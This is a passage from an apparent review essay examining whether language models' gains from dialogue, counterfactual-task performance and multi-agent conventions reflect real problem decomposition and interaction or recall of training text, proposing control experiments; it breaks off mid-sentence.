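The comparison isolates the effect of dialogue only if the two sets of examples are alike in everything else. According to the full paper of January 2026, the researchers generated 3,600 dialogues and sampled 600 that reached a correct solution, 200 for each group size. They used 500 for training and 100 for validation. The monologues solve the same 600 problems and also end in correct answers. The two sets may not be matched this way in the version that Google's abstract describes.

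The dialogues and monologues do not appear to be matched for length. Kim and colleagues describe matching the problems and answers but not the number of words, and the dialogue is longer than the monologue in all three sample pairs they publish, even without the opening descriptions of the speakers. Longer examples give the model more text to learn from and can also teach it to keep going, which helps in Countdown.

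The dialogues and monologues also differ in content. In a sample pair on number theory, one speaker in the dialogue wrongly rules out a pair of factors and the other corrects the mistake, while the monologue accepts both pairs straight away. In the paper's short illustration of a Countdown dialogue, one speaker multiplies 5 by 4 and notes that 20 is not 32, and another starts to recalculate. The corresponding monologue goes directly to (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 and checks it once.

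If the rest of the examples are like these, the dialogues taught the model to notice and recover from mistakes, and the monologues mostly did not. Given what Gandhi and colleagues found about backtracking, that difference, rather than the number of speakers, could explain much of the gap. But the sample pairs may not be representative, because they deal with number theory, combinatorics and people swapping coloured balls, whereas the fine-tuning examples were Countdown puzzles, according to the methods section.

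One difference, the layout, works against the dialogue model. The monologues have the layout that the reward favours, with one block of reasoning and one answer, while the dialogues give each speaker a numbered block and end with a group solution. If the scoring rule was the same for both models, the dialogue model learned faster despite starting with the less suitable layout.

A third set of examples would settle what the speakers contribute. It would consist of monologues that make the same mistakes as the dialogues, correct them at the same points and have the same length:

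> 30 − 25 = 5, and 5 × 4 = 20. That is not 32, and the 3 is unused. Adding the 3 before multiplying gives 8, and 8 × 4 = 32.

If a model fine-tuned on such examples improved as quickly as the dialogue model, the benefit would come from the corrections. If it improved more slowly, the conversational format would be helping in some way that the individual steps do not explain.

The researchers could also vary the number of speakers. They already have equal numbers of examples with two, three and four speakers, so they could fine-tune a separate model on each group. If models trained on more speakers learned faster from examples of the same length with the same number of corrections, it would be hard to attribute the difference to backtracking.

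### Transfer to another task

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of dialogue carries over to a different subject. They fine-tuned models on Countdown dialogues, then rewarded them for distinguishing true political headlines from fabricated ones, using 23,299 claims that the website PolitiFact had checked. These models improved faster than models without fine-tuning.

The dialogues contained no political headlines, so the models cannot have learned the answers from them. The reported comparison leaves out the model fine-tuned on monologues, so it is unclear what the models did learn. Any 500 worked examples might have taught a base model to reason before answering and to finish with a single answer, which would help with almost any task that rewards right answers. We could attribute the transfer to dialogue only if the monologue model improved more slowly on the same headlines.

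Judging short headlines is also a poor test of decomposition. A solver can split a Countdown puzzle into subgoals and check each one, but a short headline often has no such parts, and judging it depends heavily on what the model already knows about politics. Faster learning on headlines might show that a habit of doubting first impressions helps with both tasks, but it would be weak evidence that the model had learned to divide problems. A better test would be a task that looks different from Countdown but has a similar structure, such as planning a journey through several towns within a fixed budget.

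### Discovery or selection

The results of the reward experiments fit two readings. On the discovery reading, a model rewarded for accuracy learns that questioning and objecting lead to right answers, and would learn this whatever text it had been trained on. Kim and colleagues favour this reading when they write that social reasoning "emerges autonomously" through reward training. On the selection reading, the model has already learned a conversational way of working through problems from its training text, and the reward makes the model use it more often because it accompanies right answers.

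The selection reading currently has better support. In the only one of these studies where the researchers knew the whole corpus, reward training amplified a style the corpus contained. Gandhi and colleagues showed that text added before reward training changes what that training can achieve. Kim and colleagues' experiment fits both readings, because Qwen's corpus is unknown and almost certainly includes conversations about mathematics.

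A dialogue style selected from the corpus may still help a model catch its mistakes. The readings differ on what would happen if the corpus had never contained that style.

An experiment could test this by removing dialogue before pretraining. Researchers would build three corpora and train a model on each:

- worked problems in monologue, with no conversation anywhere in the corpus
- the same problems with the same steps, mistakes and corrections, written as exchanges between speakers
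- the monologues together with conversations about unrelated subjects, such as holidays and cooking

All the models would then receive the same reward for accuracy alone. To make the first corpus, it would be better to rewrite each forum exchange as a monologue with the same content than to delete the threads, because deleting them would remove much of the mathematics. A problem followed by its solution is already a kind of question and answer, so the researchers would count only exchanges inside a solution. They would also need to avoid counting every rejected sum as a conflict.

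The result for the first model would have to be read together with its accuracy.

| Outcome for the model pretrained without dialogue | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Dialogue appears, and the model does worse without it | Reward training discovered a useful strategy |
| Dialogue appears, but the model does as well without it | Reward training produced the pattern as a by-product |
| No dialogue appears, and accuracy matches that of the model trained on exchanges | Dialogue is one style among others, and the corpus supplies it |
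| No dialogue appears, and accuracy stays lower | Dialogue helps, but reward training cannot find it unaided |

The third corpus would show whether training on ordinary chat is enough for a model to start talking its way through arithmetic after reward training. If it is, the model would have transferred a conversational form from one subject to another, and a search for conversations about mathematics would miss the source. If only the model trained on exchanges did so, it probably learned the form together with the way of working.

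None of the three sets of experiments described here includes this test. Zhao and colleagues controlled the whole corpus but varied code and prose. Gandhi and colleagues added text to an already pretrained model, and Kim and colleagues changed only the fine-tuning examples. The test looks feasible, since *Echo Chamber* shows that models with 150 million parameters can learn enough arithmetic to produce some correct answers for a reward to reinforce. It would need several runs for each corpus and at least two model sizes, because the preferred style changed between 150 million and 1 billion parameters.

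A variation would test selection more directly by training two models on corpora with inserted dialogue, which would mostly accompany correct solutions in the first corpus and wrong ones in the second. If reward training only reinforces whatever accompanied correct solutions, dialogue should become more common in the first model and disappear from the second. If dialogue helps by making the model check its work, it should recover in the second model too, as attempts in which a speaker catches a mistake begin to receive the reward.

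## Testing the same problem in an unfamiliar format

Researchers can control the training text only for models they train themselves. If a finished model's training text is secret, they can change the problem instead. They keep the problem's structure, replace everything a memorised pattern could match, and test whether the model still splits the problem correctly.

How much of a problem testers need to replace depends on the degree of memorisation they want to rule out. According to *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide to evaluation, near-exact retrieval typically works only if the problem's surface changes very little, so new wording is enough to prevent it. A memorised template is more likely to keep working when the wording changes.

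### Three kinds of change

A new surface gives the parts of the problem new names. Suppose an experimenter replaces the digits in Countdown with letters (0 is k, 2 is m, 3 is r, 4 is t, 5 is b, 8 is d, and so on) and calls addition, subtraction and multiplication "pel", "zil" and "vop". The puzzle "make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4" becomes "make rm from mb, rk, r and t". The solution tree keeps its shape:

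```
32 = ×                    rm = vop
├── 8 = +                 ├── d = pel
│   ├── 5 = −             │   ├── b = zil
│   │   ├── 30            │   │   ├── rk
│   │   └── 25            │   │   └── mb
│   └── 3                 │   └── r
└── 4                     └── t
```

A model that splits the puzzle must still make d from three of the numbers and combine it with t. But if the prompt includes the key to the letters, the model can translate the puzzle back into ordinary numerals and recall the published solution. The experimenter should therefore also choose numbers that no published puzzle uses.

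Changing the number base changes the results of the operations. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, so "25" means twenty-three and "30" means twenty-seven. The published solution, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4, now comes to twenty-eight, which is written as 31 in base 9. A target of 32 therefore detects recitation, because a model that repeats the published solution will be wrong. One correct solution is 25 + (30 − 3) ÷ 4, because 30 − 3 is 26 in base 9, a quarter of that is 6, and 25 + 6 is 32. If the experimenter sets the target to 31, the published solution works again, but its subgoals are 4 and 7 instead of 5 and 8. This target tests whether the model can apply a familiar decomposition to unfamiliar arithmetic.

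A new composition keeps the same notation and individual steps but combines the steps in an order or to a depth that the model was not trained on. Examples are a Countdown puzzle with ten numbers and one whose target is the answer to another puzzle.

| Change | What differs in Countdown | What recall can still supply |
|---|---|---|
| New surface | The names of numbers and operations | A whole solution, once the model has translated the puzzle back |
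| New rules | The results of the operations | A general routine, such as dividing the target by one of the numbers |
| New composition | The number or order of the steps | Each single step, but not the plan that joins them |

### Crossing novelty with dialogue

This kind of test shows whether the model can still solve the problem, but not whether the dialogue helps. To test that, the experimenter needs four conditions: familiar and unfamiliar puzzles, each with dialogue allowed and with dialogue suppressed. The benefit of dialogue is the accuracy with it minus the accuracy without it, and the experimenter compares this benefit between familiar and unfamiliar puzzles. The figures in this table are invented.

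| Percentage of puzzles solved | Familiar, allowed | Familiar, suppressed | Benefit | Unfamiliar, allowed | Unfamiliar, suppressed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue is a strategy | 80 | 60 | 20 | 55 | 35 | 20 |
| Dialogue is a pattern tied to familiar material | 80 | 60 | 20 | 36 | 35 | 1 |

Accuracy falls in the unfamiliar format in both rows, so a fall alone does not show which explanation is right. With 500 different puzzles in each condition, the standard error of the difference between the two benefits is about 4 points, and a drop in benefit from 20 points to 1 would be clear. With 100 puzzles, the standard error is about 9 points, and the same drop would be borderline.

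Several confounds could produce either result.

| Confound | Misleading result | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot read the new notation | The benefit disappears | Ask simple questions in the notation first |
| The unfamiliar puzzles are too hard with or without dialogue | The benefit disappears | Use easier puzzles in the new format |
| The new notation takes more tokens, so dialogue reaches the output limit | The benefit disappears | Raise the limit and report the traces that reach it |
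| Dialogue only makes the model try more often | The benefit persists | Allow equal numbers of tokens and count correct subgoals |
| The ban on dialogue lowers accuracy by itself | The benefit persists | Impose an equally demanding ban on something irrelevant |
| The format was in the training text after all | The benefit persists | Invent a new format and keep it private |

It is hard to predict how much the ban will reduce a model's accuracy. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 89.3 and 88.7 per cent of a set of hard mathematics problems, but their accuracy diverged sharply when they had to follow a prescribed format. An experimenter therefore has to measure the effect separately for each model.

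The gain from dialogue in percentage points also depends on how many puzzles the model solves without it. A model that already solves 98 per cent of the familiar puzzles can gain at most 2 points, so the benefit of dialogue would seem to grow in the new format. A better comparison would use harder familiar puzzles, chosen so that the model solves the same share of both kinds without dialogue.

No published study appears to have run this design with dialogue. The existing studies vary the format, and a few also vary whether the model reasons in writing.

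### Arithmetic in other bases

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested language models on 11 tasks and on versions of those tasks with changed rules, which they call counterfactual tasks. In one, the model predicted the output of programs in a language identical to Python except that lists are numbered from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, was right 73.5 per cent of the time with the ordinary rule and 24.8 per cent with the changed one. Its accuracy fell less, from 98.8 to 82.7 per cent, on logic problems with premises that contradict common sense.

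Their test of two-digit addition comes closest to the crossed design. GPT-4 did 1,000 sums in each base, once answering directly and once after the instruction "Let's think step by step."

| Base | Direct answer (per cent) | Step by step (per cent) | Change (points) | Comprehension check (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | −22.1 | 98.0 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | +15.2 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | −1.8 | 100.0 |
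| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | +18.1 | 91.0 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | +11.0 | 100.0 |

Writing out the steps improved GPT-4's accuracy in three of the four unfamiliar bases, but lowered it in base 8 and did not improve it in base 10. This appears to be the opposite of what a pattern that works only on familiar material would produce. However, GPT-4 was already perfect in base 10, so it had no room to improve there, and the loss in base 8 has no simple explanation. The instruction also asked for steps rather than conversation, so the result supports written working in general, not dialogue specifically.

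The model may have failed because it did not understand the new rule, so for each task Wu and colleagues also asked an easier question whose answer differs under the old and new rules. The last column shows the results. In arithmetic, they asked which number comes next. For example, 18 is followed by 20 in base 9 but by 19 in base 10. GPT-4 answered this question correctly 90 per cent of the time in base 9 but still got most of the sums wrong, so failure to notice the base explains only a small part of the fall in accuracy.

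However, passing the check does not guarantee a fair comparison. GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6 to 88.4 per cent when the prompt contained 16 worked examples. It could apply most of the procedure after seeing examples, so the first test had understated how well it could adapt its arithmetic. Its accuracy was still 11.5 points lower than in base 10.

The new version of a task can also need an extra step. Wu and colleagues asked models for single notes from well-known melodies in an unusual key. A musician might recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it. Wu and colleagues point out that if a model relies on this method, that may be a sign it learned the melody in one key.

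Equal accuracy in both formats can also mislead. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models logical operators with invented names. With enough room to write, the models were as accurate as with the familiar operators, but they approached the problems in a markedly different way. To find out whether a model still uses the same decomposition, experimenters therefore have to check the subgoals in the trace as well as the answer.

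### Real languages in invented spelling

Puzzles from linguistics competitions are well suited to this kind of test. The solver receives some sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, works out the rules and translates new sentences. A model that already knows the language can skip the reasoning. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) prevented this by respelling the language in 82 problems from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, with up to six new spellings for each problem.

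The researchers could not swap letters at random. In one Turkish problem, the vowel in a suffix depends on the last vowel of the word, with e and i taking one form and o and u another. A new spelling that broke up these pairs would change the problem's structure and make the rule much harder to find. They therefore wrote a set of permitted swaps for each problem by hand, and two medallists from the international competition confirmed on a sample that the same steps still led to the solution.

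The best models scored about 0.59 on the original problems and at most 0.48 on the respelled ones. Counting only the worst result for each question across its spellings lowers the score of GPT-5, the strongest model, to 0.29. This figure exaggerates the effect of spelling, because the lowest of several scores also reflects chance errors. A model that was right 90 per cent of the time regardless of spelling would get all seven versions of a question right only 48 per cent of the time.

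People do worse on unfamiliar formats too, so Khouja and colleagues measured by how much. They randomly assigned 172 people to original or respelled versions of six easy problems, and performance was 5.7 per cent lower on the respelled ones. On the same problems, the average across all the models fell from 0.45 to 0.37. The reasoning models lost only 5.8 points, about as much as the people, so unfamiliarity alone could account for their drop on these problems. The comparison may not hold for the hard problems, which the volunteers did not attempt.

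Other results do point to knowledge of the languages. The drop was very large for some widely spoken languages (0.59 for the Japanese and Finnish problems), and among the hardest problems it grew with the number of speakers. Strange letters alone would not produce that relationship. A similar drop occurred on five problems that the organisers had not yet published, so it is not evidence that the models had memorised the answers. Instead of reasoning, the models seem to have recalled what they knew of the language, which is different from recalling a solution.

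For two problems that Claude 3.7 solved in every spelling, the researchers found traces in which the model still identified prefixes and suffixes and worked out their meaning. These steps are subgoals, and the model must have derived them from the problem text, since the respelled prefixes belong to no language. In many other traces, the model repeated an analysis or contradicted an earlier one. When the researchers gave four models the solution steps for two other problems, the models' average score on the respelled versions rose from 0.66 to 0.76, so part of the difficulty was finding the steps rather than reading the script.

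The choice of symbols affects the result in ways that are hard to predict. *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023) reports that ChatGPT reasoned better with short labels such as "r1" than with random letters, which it tended to process in fragments. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026), newer models predicted several moves ahead in 35 games and did better with random strings than with numbered placeholders. Ordinary words with misleading meanings lowered their performance most, though the overall loss was mild. Khouja and colleagues split the text into single characters for one model and its scores did not improve, so awkward tokens are a less likely cause of the drop they found.

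Changing a problem's format can also add steps to the solution. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) reports average losses of 41 to 49 per cent on logically equivalent questions, and two students checked that the versions matched. But one reformatted question replaces the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 with Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. The solver has to decode the planets before looking for the pattern, so the two versions may be logically equivalent but still take different numbers of steps to solve.

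Wrong answers can help identify the cause of a failure. In the base-9 puzzle, a reciting model would produce one particular wrong solution, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. *MemoReason* (2026) applies the same idea to reading by asking the same questions about factual documents and about versions with fictitious names and figures. Accuracy fell by up to 15.7 per cent on the fictitious versions, but the models rarely gave the real-world answer. Familiar content evidently helped in some way other than supplying the answer.

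### Familiar steps in new combinations

Nobody can be sure which combinations of steps appeared in a finished model's training data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, removed this uncertainty by training models from scratch on strings of letters. The models learned two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so that APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem required two operations in a row, and the model wrote the intermediate string before the answer.

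The models always got the whole chain right on pairs of operations they had seen in training. When they had learned three of the four possible pairs, they were tested on the fourth, which was moving the first letter to the end twice. They always got the intermediate string right, but they got the final string right only 0.01 per cent of the time.

The reverse also happened when models trained only to change the letters and then move the first one to the end were asked to do the same steps in the opposite order. They got every answer right but every intermediate string wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order (APPLE ends as CCYRN), so a model that keeps to the order it learned writes NCCYR instead of PPLEA as its intermediate string but still gets the right answer. An experimenter who scored only the answers would have reported perfect transfer to a new combination.

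These models had seen very few combinations, however, and had little reason to learn that the operations combine freely. Further training on the missing pair, amounting to 0.015 per cent of the data, was enough for them to handle it. That percentage of all possible four-letter strings is about 69. The models could hardly have memorised the remaining answers from so few examples, so they must have reused what they already knew about the operations. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (14 billion) showed similar weaknesses, but they were tested on the same artificial tasks.

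Zhao, Tan and colleagues also support their view with a theorem:

**test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B · √(log(1/δ) / 2n)**

B is the largest possible error on one example, n is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. Δ measures how far the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. A new combination never occurs in training, so Δ is 1 and the bound is larger than 2B, even though the error can never exceed B. The theorem is therefore consistent with models failing on new combinations but does not predict it, so the argument depends on the experiments.

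*Beyond Memorization* (2026) found a comparable failure in fully trained models. The task was to design a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and accepts or rejects it. The models always succeeded with a familiar rule about the positions of symbols, but all of them failed when a problem combined such rules with restrictions on order. The paper attributes this to retrieval of known patterns. The size of the required machine could also explain the failures, because the number of states needed to enforce two rules at once may be the product of the numbers needed for each rule alone. Testing the models on a familiar problem that needs an equally large machine would distinguish between these explanations.

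### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Greater depth was also the subject of a public dispute in 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

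The researchers compared reasoning models with closely related models that do not reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The non-reasoning models did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, both failed almost completely, and the reasoning models wrote shorter reasoning traces as the puzzles became harder. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help.

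Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the results reflected the experiment's design. His most serious objection concerned a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, yet Shojaee and colleagues had scored the models as failing those cases. They accepted the objection and removed the cases. They added that most models already failed with three pairs, which requires only 11 crossings, so the correction leaves their main finding in place.

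Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room or stopped early to avoid a long answer. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks but not for 13, and the revised paper leaves out anything above 12. But accuracy collapsed at around 8 disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen's first draft overestimated the tokens required, and the argument in the corrected version depends on models choosing to stop. According to Shojaee and colleagues, the first error with 8 disks typically comes at about the 40th of 255 moves. A model that cut its list short would leave out later moves, not make a wrong one so early.

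A constant error rate per move does not explain the collapse either. If each move independently had a 0.999 chance of being right, a model would solve 97 per cent of puzzles with 5 disks (31 moves) and 77 per cent with 8. Claude 3.7 was nearly perfect with 5 disks and close to zero with 8, so its error rate per move must have risen with the size of the puzzle.

Lawsen's last objection bears most directly on decomposition. When asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models produced a correct one in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The program contains the full decomposition: move all the disks but the largest out of the way, move the largest, then put the others back on top of it. Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. This is a fair objection, since a model could recite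 the program without having decomposed the problem itself. But writing out 255 moves tests whether a model can carry out a plan rather than find one, so neither version of the task distinguishes recall from decomposition.

Changing a rule would be a better test. If disks may move only between neighbouring pegs, the largest disk must travel in two stages, and the stack of smaller disks must be moved three times instead of twice. The textbook program would print illegal moves, but a correct program would still be only a few lines long. This variant has also been published, so the experimenter would need to disguise it.

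### How long a format stays novel

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 9 is not new and that they could not know how often it appeared in their models' training data. GPT-4's direct answers were better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. Because familiarity is a matter of degree, an experimenter can test several formats and plot the benefit of dialogue against how common each format is in a searchable corpus.

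Publishing any format makes it more familiar to later models. *MemoReason* and *LingOly-TOO* both let researchers generate fresh versions, which protects against memorised answers but not against a model that has learned how the problems are disguised. The letter-string experiments suggest that a few dozen examples could be enough for a model to learn this. Disguised games for groups of agents have the same problem. The safest approach is to invent a format after the model's training data ends, test it once, and build a different one for the next model.

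## Telling interaction from recall in groups of agents

A group of agents contains separate speakers, since each agent is its own run of a model, with its own prompt and record of earlier events. But the agents may still be repeating what they learned about groups instead of responding to one another. Researchers have argued about this most directly over a game in which agents choose names.

### The naming game

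In each round of the naming game, two agents drawn at random from a group each pick a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they differ. Agents earn points only for matching their current partner, not for agreement across the whole group.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with groups of 24 agents. Each group used one model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Llama. Agents chose a name from ten letters, listed in a new random order each time. The prompt gave both players' choices and the points from the agent's last five rounds. It described a two-player game and did not mention a group.

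Every group settled on a single letter. Three of the models needed about 15 rounds, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing from 26 letters also reached agreement.

Some letters won more often than others, even with models whose agents showed no significant preference on their first move. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to two letters, such as M and Q. By the third round, agents treated the two letters differently. After one particular history of two failed rounds, they chose M 84.8 per cent of the time, but when the letters in that history were swapped, they chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. With repeated play, this difference grew into a group-wide preference.

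### The objection

Barrie and Törnberg call these results observationally equivalent to data leakage. One of their two objections is that the simulation program itself contains the naming game's usual rule that an agent drops all its other names once it succeeds with one, which would make later matches on that name unsurprising. It is unclear how much this rule constrained the agents. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, defend it as a standard part of the game. But in their original description, agents see the full list of names every time, and the agents repeated a successful name 99.4 per cent of the time, whereas a strictly enforced rule would give 100 per cent.

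The more important objection is that the models' training data may have included descriptions of such games. Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's prompt to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled a known theory, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice. Fewer correctly predicted that play would converge on one name.

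This shows that the models could have drawn on published research, but not that they did so while playing. The question about known theories also prompted them to look for one. A model may name a theory when asked and still choose its next letter based on the history in the prompt. Flint Ashery and colleagues make a similar point but concede that it is hard to test conclusively. They also accept that leakage may spoil other experiments. In informal tests of the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses, most models reported basing their choices on the literature.

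### The reply

Flint Ashery and colleagues asked several models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. An agent with that view has good reason to keep the first name that works. But if all the agents did that, the group would never agree, because different pairs would have started with different names. The agents must therefore have changed names in response to later partners.

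With two letters, agents nearly always repeated their first choice after a success and switched 97.3 per cent of the time after a failure. If they followed this rule throughout, an agent using M and one using Q would both fail and switch, exchanging letters, while two agents that matched would keep theirs. A group that started with 12 agents on each letter would stay that way, apart from slow drift caused by exceptions to the rule. A memorised rule of "repeat after success, switch after failure" therefore cannot explain agreement, which must depend on how agents use the older rounds in their memory.

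Recognising the game also doesn't help an agent choose a letter, because all the letters earn the same reward. Different groups running the same model settled on different letters, so they were not following one fixed answer. The outcome also depended on what other agents did. Flint Ashery and colleagues took groups that had agreed on one letter and added agents that always chose a different one. Once there were enough of these agents, the whole group switched.

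They think the most direct challenge to leakage comes from Llama 3.1. Some of its groups abandoned a letter they had agreed on and moved to the other one, although no agent had been told to promote it. An agent that followed the textbook advice to keep a successful convention would not do this. The result is good evidence that these agents were not following that advice, but it does not rule out other effects of the training text, which may also be why Llama 3.1 favours one letter over another.

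Interaction and recall can occur together, and much of the disagreement comes from treating them as alternatives. Barrie and Törnberg show that the agents could have learned how to play from their training text, and Flint Ashery and colleagues show that the group's choice depends on how the agents interact. People can also draw on what they have learned while responding to others. Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students reached the equilibrium of coordination games more often than others did, and those students were still responding to their partners.

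### Controls for recall

Four controls would help to separate the effects of interaction and recall. The table gives their predictions for the naming game.

| Control | Prediction if agents adapt to one another | Prediction if agents reproduce a learned outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise and change the rules | Choices come to fit the new rules | The group still settles on one name |
| Replay partners' choices from another group | Agents move towards the other group's name | Choices stay the same |
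| Run isolated copies of the agents | Agreement falls to the level expected by chance | Agreement persists |
| Mix different models in one group | Agreement survives, perhaps more slowly | Agents split according to their models' preferences |

Barrie and Törnberg doubt that replacing the letters with unusual symbols would stop a model from recognising the game's structure, so changing the reward would be more informative. If pairs scored only for choosing different names, a group that reproduced the published result would lose every round. Textbooks also describe games that reward different choices, though, so a rule invented for the experiment would be better still.

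Replaying recorded choices preserves the kind of messages an agent receives but stops its behaviour from influencing them. An agent whose group is settling on M can be given choices recorded from a group that settled on Q. If the agent is following its partners, it should move to Q. Shuffling messages within one group would be a poor control here, because partners are already random and anonymous. Shuffling would be more useful where each message answers a particular request, as on a shared software project.

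Isolated copies of the agents receive the same prompt as the group but no information about partners. If each copy is equally likely to choose any of ten letters, two copies will match about 10 per cent of the time, so near-perfect agreement in a real group must come from interaction. With the full alphabet, however, the agents in Flint Ashery and colleagues' experiment overwhelmingly chose A on their first move, so isolated copies would mostly agree without exchanging anything. Agreement is evidence of interaction only if it exceeds the agreement between isolated copies.

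Mixed groups reduce the effect of shared preferences, since the favoured letters differ between models. The models still share knowledge, because different developers train them on much of the same public text. A failure to agree would also be ambiguous, since it could mean that one model follows its partners less reliably than the others.

### Agreement without division of labour

Even when agents clearly respond to one another, they may not be dividing up any work. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied agreement among agents in a simpler setting in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), a version of which appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026. Each agent saw a list of the other agents, identified by random names, and the opinion each supported, which was either the letter k or the letter z. The prompt asked the agent which opinion it wanted to support, without requesting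 agreement or offering a reward. Agents updated one at a time and had no memory of earlier rounds.

Half the agents started with each opinion. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For nine of the ten models, the probability of choosing the first opinion approximately followed

**P(m) = ½ · [tanh(βm) + 1]**

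Here m is the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second, and β is the majority force. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random. If β is 2 and 30 of 50 agents support the first opinion, m is 0.2 and the agent adopts that opinion with probability 0.69. With 40 supporters, the probability is 0.92, so a small majority tends to grow.

De Marzo and colleagues use an analogy with a model of magnetism to calculate that N agents quickly reach full agreement only if the majority force, β, is greater than about half the natural logarithm of N. This threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β was lower in larger groups, and the largest group that could quickly reach full agreement was estimated at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

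The design controls well for one kind of recall. Models tend to prefer some labels to others, and strongly prefer "yes" to "no", so De Marzo and colleagues chose neutral labels and randomly swapped their meanings between updates. An agent with a fixed preference for k would then support each opinion half the time, so agreement must depend on the list. But the experiment does not show why agents follow a majority. A model could have learned to do so from accounts of human conformity, or it might simply continue a list with the letter that appears most often.

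The agents also had no task to divide. Once they agreed, they all gave the same answer, which any one of them could have given alone. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", but not that agents can already work together on complex tasks. A test for division of labour must distinguish agents that duplicate one another from agents that contribute different things.

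### Mutual information and synergy

Information theory offers a way to make this distinction. The mutual information between X and Y measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

**I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]**

The sum runs over all combinations of values, and the result is in bits. It is 0 if X and Y are independent, and 1 if Y is a fair coin toss whose outcome X completely determines.

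Suppose two agents each produce a random bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The outcome is the exclusive-or of the two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If agent 1 produces 0, the outcome is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each combination of agent 1's bit and the outcome has probability 1/4, which equals 1/2 × 1/2, so every logarithm is log₂ 1 and the mutual information is 0. The same is true of agent 2. For both bits together, each row contributes 1/4 × log₂ [ (1/4) / (1/4 × 1/2) ], or 1/4 of a bit. The four rows add up to 1 bit, so the two bits together completely determine the outcome.

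This bit is synergy, meaning information about an outcome that the agents carry jointly and neither carries alone. Partial information decomposition divides the total into four parts:

**I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy**

Redundancy is information that every agent carries on its own, and unique information is available from only one agent. In the exclusive-or example, all the information is synergy. If both agents instead copy the same random bit and the outcome is that bit, all the information is redundancy. The majority-following groups resemble this case, since any agent's final choice reveals the group's choice.

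### A guessing game for ten agents

Riedl (2025) used this approach in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* to test whether a group of agents was more than a collection of individuals. Each of ten agents guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know how many others there were. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

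Agents that all follow the same strategy will usually fail. If ten agents make identical guesses, the total is a multiple of ten, so they can't reach a target of 137. They could reach it if seven guessed 14 and three guessed 13. The agents need to behave differently, but nobody tells each one what to do.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent an identity, such as an engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt kept the personas and told agents to think about what others might guess and to "complement the group". If agents specialised under this prompt, they may have been following that instruction.

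The tests used only the agents' numbers and ignored the rest of what they wrote. This is an advantage because the text was full of team talk, which does not show that any agent adjusted its guess to another's. For example, one agent wrote that clever companions would "flank" its guess with 8 and 10.

One test measured how much synergy pairs of agents carried about their joint next guesses. Another compared the whole group's error with the individual guesses:

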